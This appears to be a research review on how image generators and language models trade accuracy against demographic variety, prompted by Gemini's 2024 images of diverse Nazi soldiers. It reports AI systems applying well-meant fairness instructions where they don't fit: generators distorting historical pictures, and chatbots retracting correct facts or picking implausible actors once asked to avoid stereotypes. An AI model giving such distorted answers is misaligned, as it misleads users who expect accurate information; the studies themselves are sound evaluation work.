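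Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators, including DALL·E 3, Adobe's Firefly, Google's Imagen 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Nearly all had high precision and much lower recall, meaning they rarely drew a female pope but kept drawing the same kind of farmer. Firefly, the exception, varied people more than any other generator, including people whose race or sex the prompt had fixed.

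Firefly also had the best overall score, which combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, a generator that varies people too freely has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.90, for an F1 of 0.79. A cautious generator with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.50 has an F1 of 0.66. Wrongly leaving out a female farmer and wrongly adding a female pope count equally in F1, but the public's reaction to Gemini suggests that most people weigh these errors very differently.

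Friedrich and colleagues' attempts to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 are useful for understanding Google's case. Pushing each picture at random towards a sex and a race increased variety but also changed how popes were shown. The same kind of push did much better when a language model first worked out which traits each prompt left open. Writing the language model's answers into the prompt did best, with higher precision and recall than the unmodified generator. At least on these prompts, then, the generator didn't have to give up accuracy to get variety.

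Sixty prompts is a small sample, and some of the labels are debatable. The list of subjects with a fixed race includes the Roman legionary, although the legions recruited in North Africa and Syria. Oddly, it also includes the Olympic medal winner. Another language model, LLaVA, which has its own biases, judged the race and sex of the people in the pictures.

The paper also wrongly names Imagen 3 as the model behind Gemini's pictures in February 2024. By Google's own account, Gemini used Imagen 2. The mistake doesn't affect the tests, which did use Imagen 3. They provide an outside check that was missing when Google brought back pictures of people. The check included popes and samurai, and Imagen 3 did fairly well on it. But testing the generator alone can't show what Google still adds around it.

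*FairImagen* (2025) reports a similar result on a narrower question, using a method that edits the numbers encoding a prompt to weaken their association with one sex or race. For roles historically held by men, adding diversity to the prompt's wording put women into the pictures, while editing the encoding left the people male. Editing the encoding also made pictures of chief executives more varied. Chen and colleagues object that such methods can distort what the user meant or produce people of ambiguous race and sex.

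### A proof that the aims conflict

Huang and colleagues proved mathematically that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. Their work began with Gemini's images of Vikings and Nazis, but their test is about present-day America, using 19 statistics, such as weekly income, life expectancy and voter turnout, broken down by sex and race.

For each statistic, Huang and colleagues wrote two kinds of question. An objective question asks which group has the highest or lowest figure, and has a correct answer. A subjective question describes a situation in which the statistic shouldn't decide the answer. For example, a teacher might have to guess which of four children, described by name, age, sex and race, is most likely to get into university. Huang and colleagues want the model to choose at random here, because a fact about a group reveals little about a particular child. Some versions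 are designed to elicit a stereotype, such as by quoting the statistic first or mentioning a news story about one member of a group.

Their factuality score is the share of correct answers. Their fairness score has two parts. One is entropy, which is 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the groups and 0 if they all name the same group. The other compares the answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question, and is 1 if they are identical. The two combine as:

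fairness = entropy + similarity − entropy × similarity

The proof concerns entropy. If a question has k possible answers and the model is right a share a of the time, entropy can be no higher than:

−((1 − a) / log k) × log((1 − a) / (k − 1)) − a × log a / log k

With four racial groups, a model that is right 25% of the time can spread its answers evenly across them, for an entropy of 1. The highest possible entropy falls to about 0.68 at 70% accuracy and to 0 at 100%.

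The mathematics is correct, but it says less about Gemini than it might seem to. It shows that nobody can give the right answer to a question every time and also answer it at random. For one request with a settled answer, variety does cost accuracy, as everyone who saw the soldiers already knew. It doesn't follow that a system has to choose between the two across all requests. Huang and colleagues' own test asks for accuracy on one set of questions and even-handedness on the other, so a model that can tell them apart could get full marks on both. (The critics of this whole framing, such as Shaw and colleagues, would add that some extra variety makes a picture of the past more accurate.)

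Language models came fairly close to doing both, and image generators did not:

| Model | Correct on sex | Correct on race | Fairness on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% | 97.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 44.4% | 97.9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 90.6 |
| Midjourney | 48.9% | 25.4% | 87.5 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 52.0% | 22.5% | 86.5 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 49.1% | 23.5% | 61.0 |

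Guessing would give 50% on sex and 25% on race, so three of the four image generators showed essentially no knowledge of these statistics. The test is partly to blame, because it asked for things like a portrait of a person representing the highest unemployment rate, which an illustrator couldn't do much with either. But the gap supports designs in which a language model works out who belongs in a picture and the image generator only draws them.

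Statistics in the question could bias the language models' answers. When the question first stated which sex had the higher figure, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose a person of that sex about 70% of the time, instead of the correct 50%. Google released that model in the same month as the scandal, but Huang and colleagues tested only its text.

A generator can get a perfect fairness score without showing a range of people. If it drew a white woman in answer to every question, its entropy would be zero, but its answers to "highest" and "lowest" would be identical, so its fairness would be 1. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a generator doesn't associate any group with crime or poverty in particular. That is a reasonable idea of fairness for a question about shoplifters, but it is nearly the opposite of what Google wanted, which was to stop its generator from drawing the same person every time.

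### History without a diversity instruction

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) tested image generators that had no instruction like Google's and found that their pictures of the past were often wrong. This is evidence against the view, implied by some critics, that Google only had to remove its instruction to get accurate pictures of the past.

Researchers gave three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, requests such as "a person listening to music in the 17th century". Each model made ten pictures of each of 100 activities in each of ten periods, for a total of 30,000. Some showed headphones in the eighteenth century, a vacuum cleaner in the nineteenth or a laptop in the 1930s.

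De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the race and sex of the people in the generated images with a language model's estimate of what was plausible for each activity and period. The images often didn't match the estimate. This comparison is weaker than DoFaiR's, which uses checked facts about events. The requests also don't name a country. Most people farming in the seventeenth century lived in Asia, so a picture of a European farmer is accurate for Europe but unrepresentative of the world.

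They also found that 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of the seventeenth century looked like engravings, and that 83% still did when the prompt explicitly asked for photorealism. This matters for any remedy based on wording, because even if a rewriter specifies exactly who should be in a picture, the generator may still default to its usual output. Race and sex may be easier to control than style, since Friedrich and colleagues found that generators performed better when a prompt stated these traits outright.

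### What the generators drew in 2026

By 2026, the published complaints about Google's image models were mostly the opposite of those made in 2024. In February 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reported on 3,200 pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The study used four prompts that specified nothing about the person: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic".

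| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

In 2024, Krawczyk had promised variety for open-ended requests like these. For "a person", Gemini's model drew a woman 99% of the time, so a set of four pictures would show four women about 96% of the time. Google had reported that Imagen 3 drew only one sex for 15.5% of its test prompts. The newer result looks like a step backwards, but the models and tests differ.

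The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Balestrio labelled race and sex with the program DeepFace. When Huang and colleagues tested DeepFace on generated pictures, it was wrong about race in 38% of cases and about sex in 21%. These errors could easily account for a few missing Asian or Black people. They are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Balestrio also measured skin colour directly and found mostly light tones, especially in pictures from OpenAI's model. The people in Gemini's pictures had somewhat darker skin by this measure, but he thinks some of the difference was blusher.

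Balestrio used both models through the companies' programming interfaces. The Gemini app may add its own instructions, as it seems to have done in 2024, so its users may have seen more variety.

Google's Imagen line also tended to over-represent white people. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX Schnell with US census data. Each model drew 100 pictures for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% on the occupations. A classifier labelled the person as Black in only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures, although Mucher and colleagues had deliberately included occupations, places and surnames with large Black shares. For "a person from Baltimore", a city where most people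 are Black, Imagen drew far too many white people.

They measured the overall mismatch with total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of shares and halves the total. Suppose the census gives an occupation as 60% white, 15% Black, 10% Asian and 15% Hispanic, and a generator draws 85%, 0%, 5% and 10%. The differences are 25, 15, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 50, so the distance is 0.25. To match the census, 25 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group. Imagen 4 Fast averaged 0.312, almost the same as FLUX Schnell at 0.310, and Stable Diffusion was worst at 0.452.

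Stable Diffusion came last in the comparison with the census, partly because it drew many Asian people as chief executives and actors. It also had the widest range of skin tones and, on average, the darkest. Neither measure is obviously the right one for a company with users around the world.

Imagen 4 Fast's pictures for the surnames Nguyen, Kim and Tran resembled one another unusually closely, and so did its faces with dark skin. Mucher and colleagues read this sameness as a possible sign of stereotyping. The evidence is weak, because people named Kim do share ancestry and only 40 of the model's pictures showed skin that dark. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the pictures, and it agreed with two human judges nearly as well as they agreed with each other, except about who looked Hispanic.

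Chen and colleagues found that the open models FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 still produce stereotyped pictures. Their steering method reduced the stereotyping, but they focused on occupations, and a method that works well there might still produce pictures of female popes.

None of the 2026 audits tested Google's models with requests for Founding Fathers or German soldiers, so they don't show whether the original fault could return. They found that the models showed too little diversity, the problem Google's diversity instruction was meant to correct. Companies may have decided after 2024 that this was the safer fault, because fewer people notice it in any single picture. Google hasn't said so in anything it has published, and the models may simply reflect their training pictures with little correction.

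### Accurate to what?

"Accurate" has a plain meaning for the soldiers, but for a present-day request someone has to choose what it means. Mucher and colleagues compare pictures with the census but don't recommend matching it. They note that about 5% of American lawyers are Black, and leave open whether a school's image generator should match that figure or show children a more equal profession.

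A system can at least make that choice visible. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a language model first writes a target mix of people for the pictures, with its sources and a confidence score, and then writes prompts to match. One target for a doctor was 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The system records the target, so a tester can compare it with the finished pictures. The method substantially changed the range of skin tones without further training of the image generator.

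The target can be no more accurate than the language model's sources, and someone still has to decide whether "a doctor" means an American doctor. But a written target lets testers distinguish two faults that were hard to tell apart in February 2024. If Gemini had recorded a target for "a German soldier in 1943", Google's testers could have seen whether the system planned a mixed group or planned white men and then drew something else.

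## Can language models tell when equal treatment is the wrong rule?

American law provides for drafting men, but not women, into the armed forces. If a user asks a chatbot whom the government could draft, the chatbot must treat the sexes differently to answer correctly, whatever anyone thinks of the law. A chatbot that answers "both equally" may lack information about the law, or it may have that information and still default to treating groups alike.

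The same doubt applies to Gemini, which may have lacked information about who served in Hitler's army, or may have had it and varied the soldiers anyway. Researchers have since tested chatbots' written answers for difference awareness, a model's ability to recognise when treating groups differently is correct or justified. These chatbots tend to treat two groups the same, whereas Gemini's image feature varied the people it depicted. The results therefore apply to Gemini only by analogy, but in both cases a system applies a fairness rule where it doesn't fit.

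### Eight sets of questions

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) opens with Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis and uses the military draft as an example. The paper argues that fairness research has come to count any difference in treatment as bias. On 32 of the 37 earlier fairness tests for language models that it reviewed, a model scored better by ignoring group differences.

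Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. For half the questions in each set, the correct answer picks out one of two groups, and for the rest it treats both groups the same.

| Kind | Subject | A question where the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | religion | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians? |
| Fact | occupations | Which group is overrepresented in this job? |
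| Fact | US law | To which religious group could a synagogue restrict its search for a director? |
| Fact | asylum | Which religious group could more reasonably claim persecution in Mexico? |
| Value | stereotypes | Is it more harmful to assume that a man with a wheelchair or a man with a briefcase misunderstood a discussion? |
| Value | offensive phrases | Which of two phrases, identical except for the group, is more harmful? |
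| Value | affirmative action | Should there be more effort to recruit Black or white management analysts? |
| Value | cultural appropriation | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party? |

The matching questions catch a model that sees differences everywhere. One replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, which anyone may wear.

Wang and colleagues score the two abilities separately. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness takes those correct picks and divides them by the same number plus the times the model picked a group when it should have treated both alike. Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times out of 1,000, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000 questions:

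difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

Guessing scores about 0.33 on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

### Larger models, and requests to be unbiased

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Claude and GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B looked fairest on popular older tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones.

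Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad academic exam, had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. At one point the paper's text says their difference awareness was worse, but the accompanying chart shows no correlation. Ten models are too few to settle the question, but these results give no reason to expect that a bigger model alone will fix the problem.

For five of the models, the researchers could also test the version from before post-training. The post-trained version did better on both scores, so post-training didn't simply remove the ability either.

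In the most telling experiment, Wang and colleagues asked three of the larger models to be fair, using four prompts from earlier research. One prompt was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on questions about values but also on questions of fact. Once asked to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

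That model had the knowledge, because it had just used it. One of the four prompts was likely to cause errors, since it told the model that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal. The milder prompts only asked for an unbiased answer, and the correct answer was already unbiased.

Wang and colleagues then tried the opposite, with three prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences. Difference awareness rose on the value questions, but contextual awareness generally fell. The prompts made models more likely to distinguish between groups even where they shouldn't. Adding a general request for diversity to every image prompt has the same weakness.

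### Asking first whether the groups differ

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a better procedure might bring it out. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. They suggest that models do this with fairness. Instead of working out whether the difference between groups matters and what follows from it, the model answers whether the groups are being treated the same.

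In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the model first reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls and labels the question "liberty" if group membership shouldn't matter or "difference" if it should. Then it answers the question. They tested this on ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna, using the four sets of value questions. They left out the factual sets because a model might get those wrong just from not knowing the facts.

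The two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 pairings of model and question set. The alternatives were asking for a direct answer, asking the model to reconsider, giving it the two principles without the extra step, and giving it two worked examples from the same question set. On affirmative action, the two-step method scored highest for all ten models.

But difference awareness counts only the questions where groups differ, so a model can raise its score by distinguishing between groups more often. On affirmative action, Qwen2.5-14B's direct answers were right on 51% of the questions that called for a distinction and 78% of those that called for equal treatment. When it labelled each question before answering, it got 87% of the first kind right and 13% of the second. It had labelled every question "difference", so the labels did not separate the two kinds.

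Overall accuracy, which counts both halves, gives a fairer picture. These are averages of the ten models' published scores, with guessing at 33%:

| Questions | Direct answer | Model chooses the label | Researchers supply the correct label | Researchers supply the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stereotypes | 29% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| offensive phrases | 60% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| affirmative action | 55% | 55% | 77% | 38% |
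| cultural appropriation | 65% | 64% | 76% | 56% |

On stereotypes and offensive phrases, the extra step raised scores by 11 or 12 points, but it helped nearly as much when the label was wrong, so the gain didn't come from working out whether the groups differed. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on both sets with wrong labels than with correct ones.

When given the correct label, the models improved over their direct answers by 22 points on affirmative action and 11 points on cultural appropriation. When they had to choose the label themselves, they did not improve. This is evidence against the theory that models already have the judgement and only need a procedure to bring it out. At least on these questions, the models lacked the judgement about when a distinction is called for.

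Language models don't always default to equal treatment. When asked directly about affirmative action, Qwen2.5-7B tended to pick a group whether or not the question called for it. It picked the right group in 87% of the questions where it should have picked one, but chose equal treatment in only about 15% of the questions where that was the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge over-differentiation as a drawback and report that most models heavily favored one label. Some of the published label rates are hard to reconcile with the scores. Kimi K2.6 supposedly labelled only one in 2,000 cultural appropriation questions "difference", yet it scored 79% on the questions that called for a distinction. That is close to the 82% it scored when the researchers supplied the "difference" label, and far from the 57% it scored when they supplied "liberty".

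The researchers' set-up also favours their theory. It limited every answer to a single token (a word or part of one), so no model could reason before it replied. A model that has to answer at once may well apply the easy rule. Many current models reason at length before answering, and some might take the two steps without being asked.

### Looking for the default inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also looked for equal treatment in the models' internal activity. They labeled each question "difference" and then "liberty", and recorded which artificial neurons changed most. Switching off the neurons tied to a principle hurt answers that relied on it far more than switching off the same number at random. In six of the seven open models that answered without any label, the "liberty" neurons were more active than the "difference" neurons on over 70% of questions.

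This fits the idea of a default, but the method finds neurons that respond to a word in the prompt, and the model may use different neurons when the prompt doesn't contain that word.

Older evidence supports the narrower claim that tuning can change when a model uses a concept it has. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3. The tuned model almost always disagreed when asked directly whether "black" goes with things like guilt and weapons. But when asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it gave "black" the negative word 91% of the time, compared with 64% for the raw model. The tuned model's internal activity suggested that it was reading "black" and "white" as colours. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, it represented race, and the rate fell to 39%.

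Sun and colleagues conclude that the tuned model's safeguards failed to switch on because it hadn't registered that the question was about race. The 91% is a weaker measure of racism than it looks, since a model that reads "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" because revolvers are often black. The finding about the names is more useful here because it shows that the model could represent race, and that whether it did depended on how plainly the prompt raised it.

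### Asked in the abstract, a model sees differences everywhere

*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step separately. It used all eight of Wang and colleagues' question sets, but asked models only whether a correct answer would require recognising real differences between groups. Llama-3-8B answered yes 89% of the time, though yes was the correct answer to only 50% of the questions. The 89% must be a share of its readable replies, because another 27% were refusals or hedges. It was right on only 11% of the questions that called for equal treatment.

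A small model that tends to treat groups alike when answering a question can also describe group differences as relevant when asked about that question. These tendencies conflict, and neither depends much on the details of the case.

Pan and colleagues had a stronger model write short explanations of the correct classifications, trained Llama-3-8B on them, and then trained it again to repair explanations that had become more harmful. Accuracy rose from 39% to 69%, almost entirely because the model did better on the equal-treatment questions. Training on the answers without explanations raised accuracy less than half as much, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that examples work better when they come with reasons.

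The second round of training was needed to correct a side effect of the first. The original model, when asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, wrongly answered that only qualifications should count. After the first round, it correctly answered yes but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The second round cut such cases by 73%. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the researchers appear to have taken the training examples for the second round from the same test questions they used to measure it.

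Accuracy reached 97% on the value questions but only 65% on the factual ones. The trained model may have learned to pick answers from the wording of the options. In the published examples of offensive phrases, the third option reads "Both phrases are equally harmful" when the groups differ and "Neither phrase is harmful" when they don't. The share of suitable answers to 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education rose from 40% to 78%, which is better evidence that the training worked.

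### When the "correct" answer is itself disputed

The draft question has an answer in law, but the affirmative action questions have one only if the reader accepts a value that Wang and colleagues state openly, that affirmative action is necessary to correct for past discrimination in employment. Many Americans reject that view. Someone who opposes racial preferences on principle would choose "no additional effort" every time and score zero for difference awareness, even if they knew all the relevant facts about race and work.

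Zhang and colleagues' questions call for extra effort when a job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and a minority group's share of it is less than three-quarters of that group's share of the whole workforce. Management analyst is one such job. Their equal-treatment questions use jobs, such as travel clerk, that pay less than 0.85 times the median and have no marked shortage of either group. The questions don't state these thresholds, so even a supporter of extra effort could draw the line elsewhere, and some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues attribute to a shortcut may be reasonable disagreement.

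Wang and colleagues say users can pick the question sets whose values they share, and advise against averaging all eight. This is a sensible way to use the test, but it makes the value questions poor evidence about whether models have knowledge they fail to use. The factual questions are better evidence, though half of the eight sets are specific to the United States and all are multiple choice.

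### From written answers to pictures

The prompts that made models retract correct facts are the closest parallel to Gemini's failures. In both cases somebody added a well-meant general instruction, and the system then failed to give an answer it could otherwise have produced. In January 2025 Wang and colleagues asked Gemini's chatbot to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. It proposed Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed. None of the three is Chinese, though this is a single exchange and the researchers had asked for something like it.

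The two-step method also resembles the image systems that first work out who belongs in a picture and then draw it. Those systems did well in tests, but their first step is easier. Whether women served as popes is a matter of record, while deciding whether a job calls for affirmative action depends on values.
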